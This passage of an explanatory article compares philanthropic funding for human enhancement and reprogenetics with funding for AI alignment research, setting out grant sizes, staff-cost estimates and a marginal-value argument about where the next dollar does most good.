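Funders have committed far less to enhancement than to alignment research. For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, set aside $2–4 million for a round on human self-enhancement and empowerment. This is about a tenth of the $20–40 million it planned for all its rounds, and the same as it allotted to climate change or to animal welfare. The fund planned to announce the grants by the end of November. Reprogenetics will probably get only part of the money, because the round also covers other technologies and philosophical research.

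Alignment has several larger sources of funding. The Alignment Project has £27 million, and Tsimerman's institute began with $10 million. The AI Safety Fund, which AI companies and philanthropists set up in 2023, has more than $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Companies spend more than any of these. If the 373 safety staff whom Glass.ai counted are paid $400,000 a year each, their pay totals about $150 million a year.

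Benson-Tilsen thinks this balance is wrong even if alignment research is more important. Most donors pick the field they consider best without checking how much funding it already receives, so a field that nobody ranks first can end up with almost none. He asks whether you would rather be the 3,000th person working on AI safety or the third working to accelerate enhancement.

Suppose each doubling of a field's budget adds the same amount of progress. Then the value of the next dollar is proportional to the field's importance divided by its current budget. With $150 million going to safety and $3 million to enhancement, the next dollar does more good in enhancement if enhancement is more than a fiftieth as important as safety.

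But that formula may not hold for a technology that is useless until it is finished. Benson-Tilsen thinks strong reprogenetics needs $200 million to $1 billion, which would take between 50 and 500 years to raise at $2–4 million a year. The timetable in which researchers start work around 2052 therefore depends on somebody spending much more, and a small grant is valuable mainly if it attracts larger ones. Companies doing fertility research will pay for some of the work.

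Some of the funding gaps are small enough for an ordinary donor to fill. The advocate with the gene-editing company said that a promising project on turning stem cells into embryos had stalled because it lacked $4 million for primate tests, which is less than Colbourn's plan would have paid one fellow for a year.

Much more money may soon be available for both options. thezvi's *Introducing Lightcone Commons* describes a new donor platform that expected to grant about $20 million in its first round, partly in anticipation of new wealth from AI companies' share sales. One per cent of what Anthropic's founders have promised to give away would cover even Benson-Tilsen's higher cost estimate for reprogenetics.
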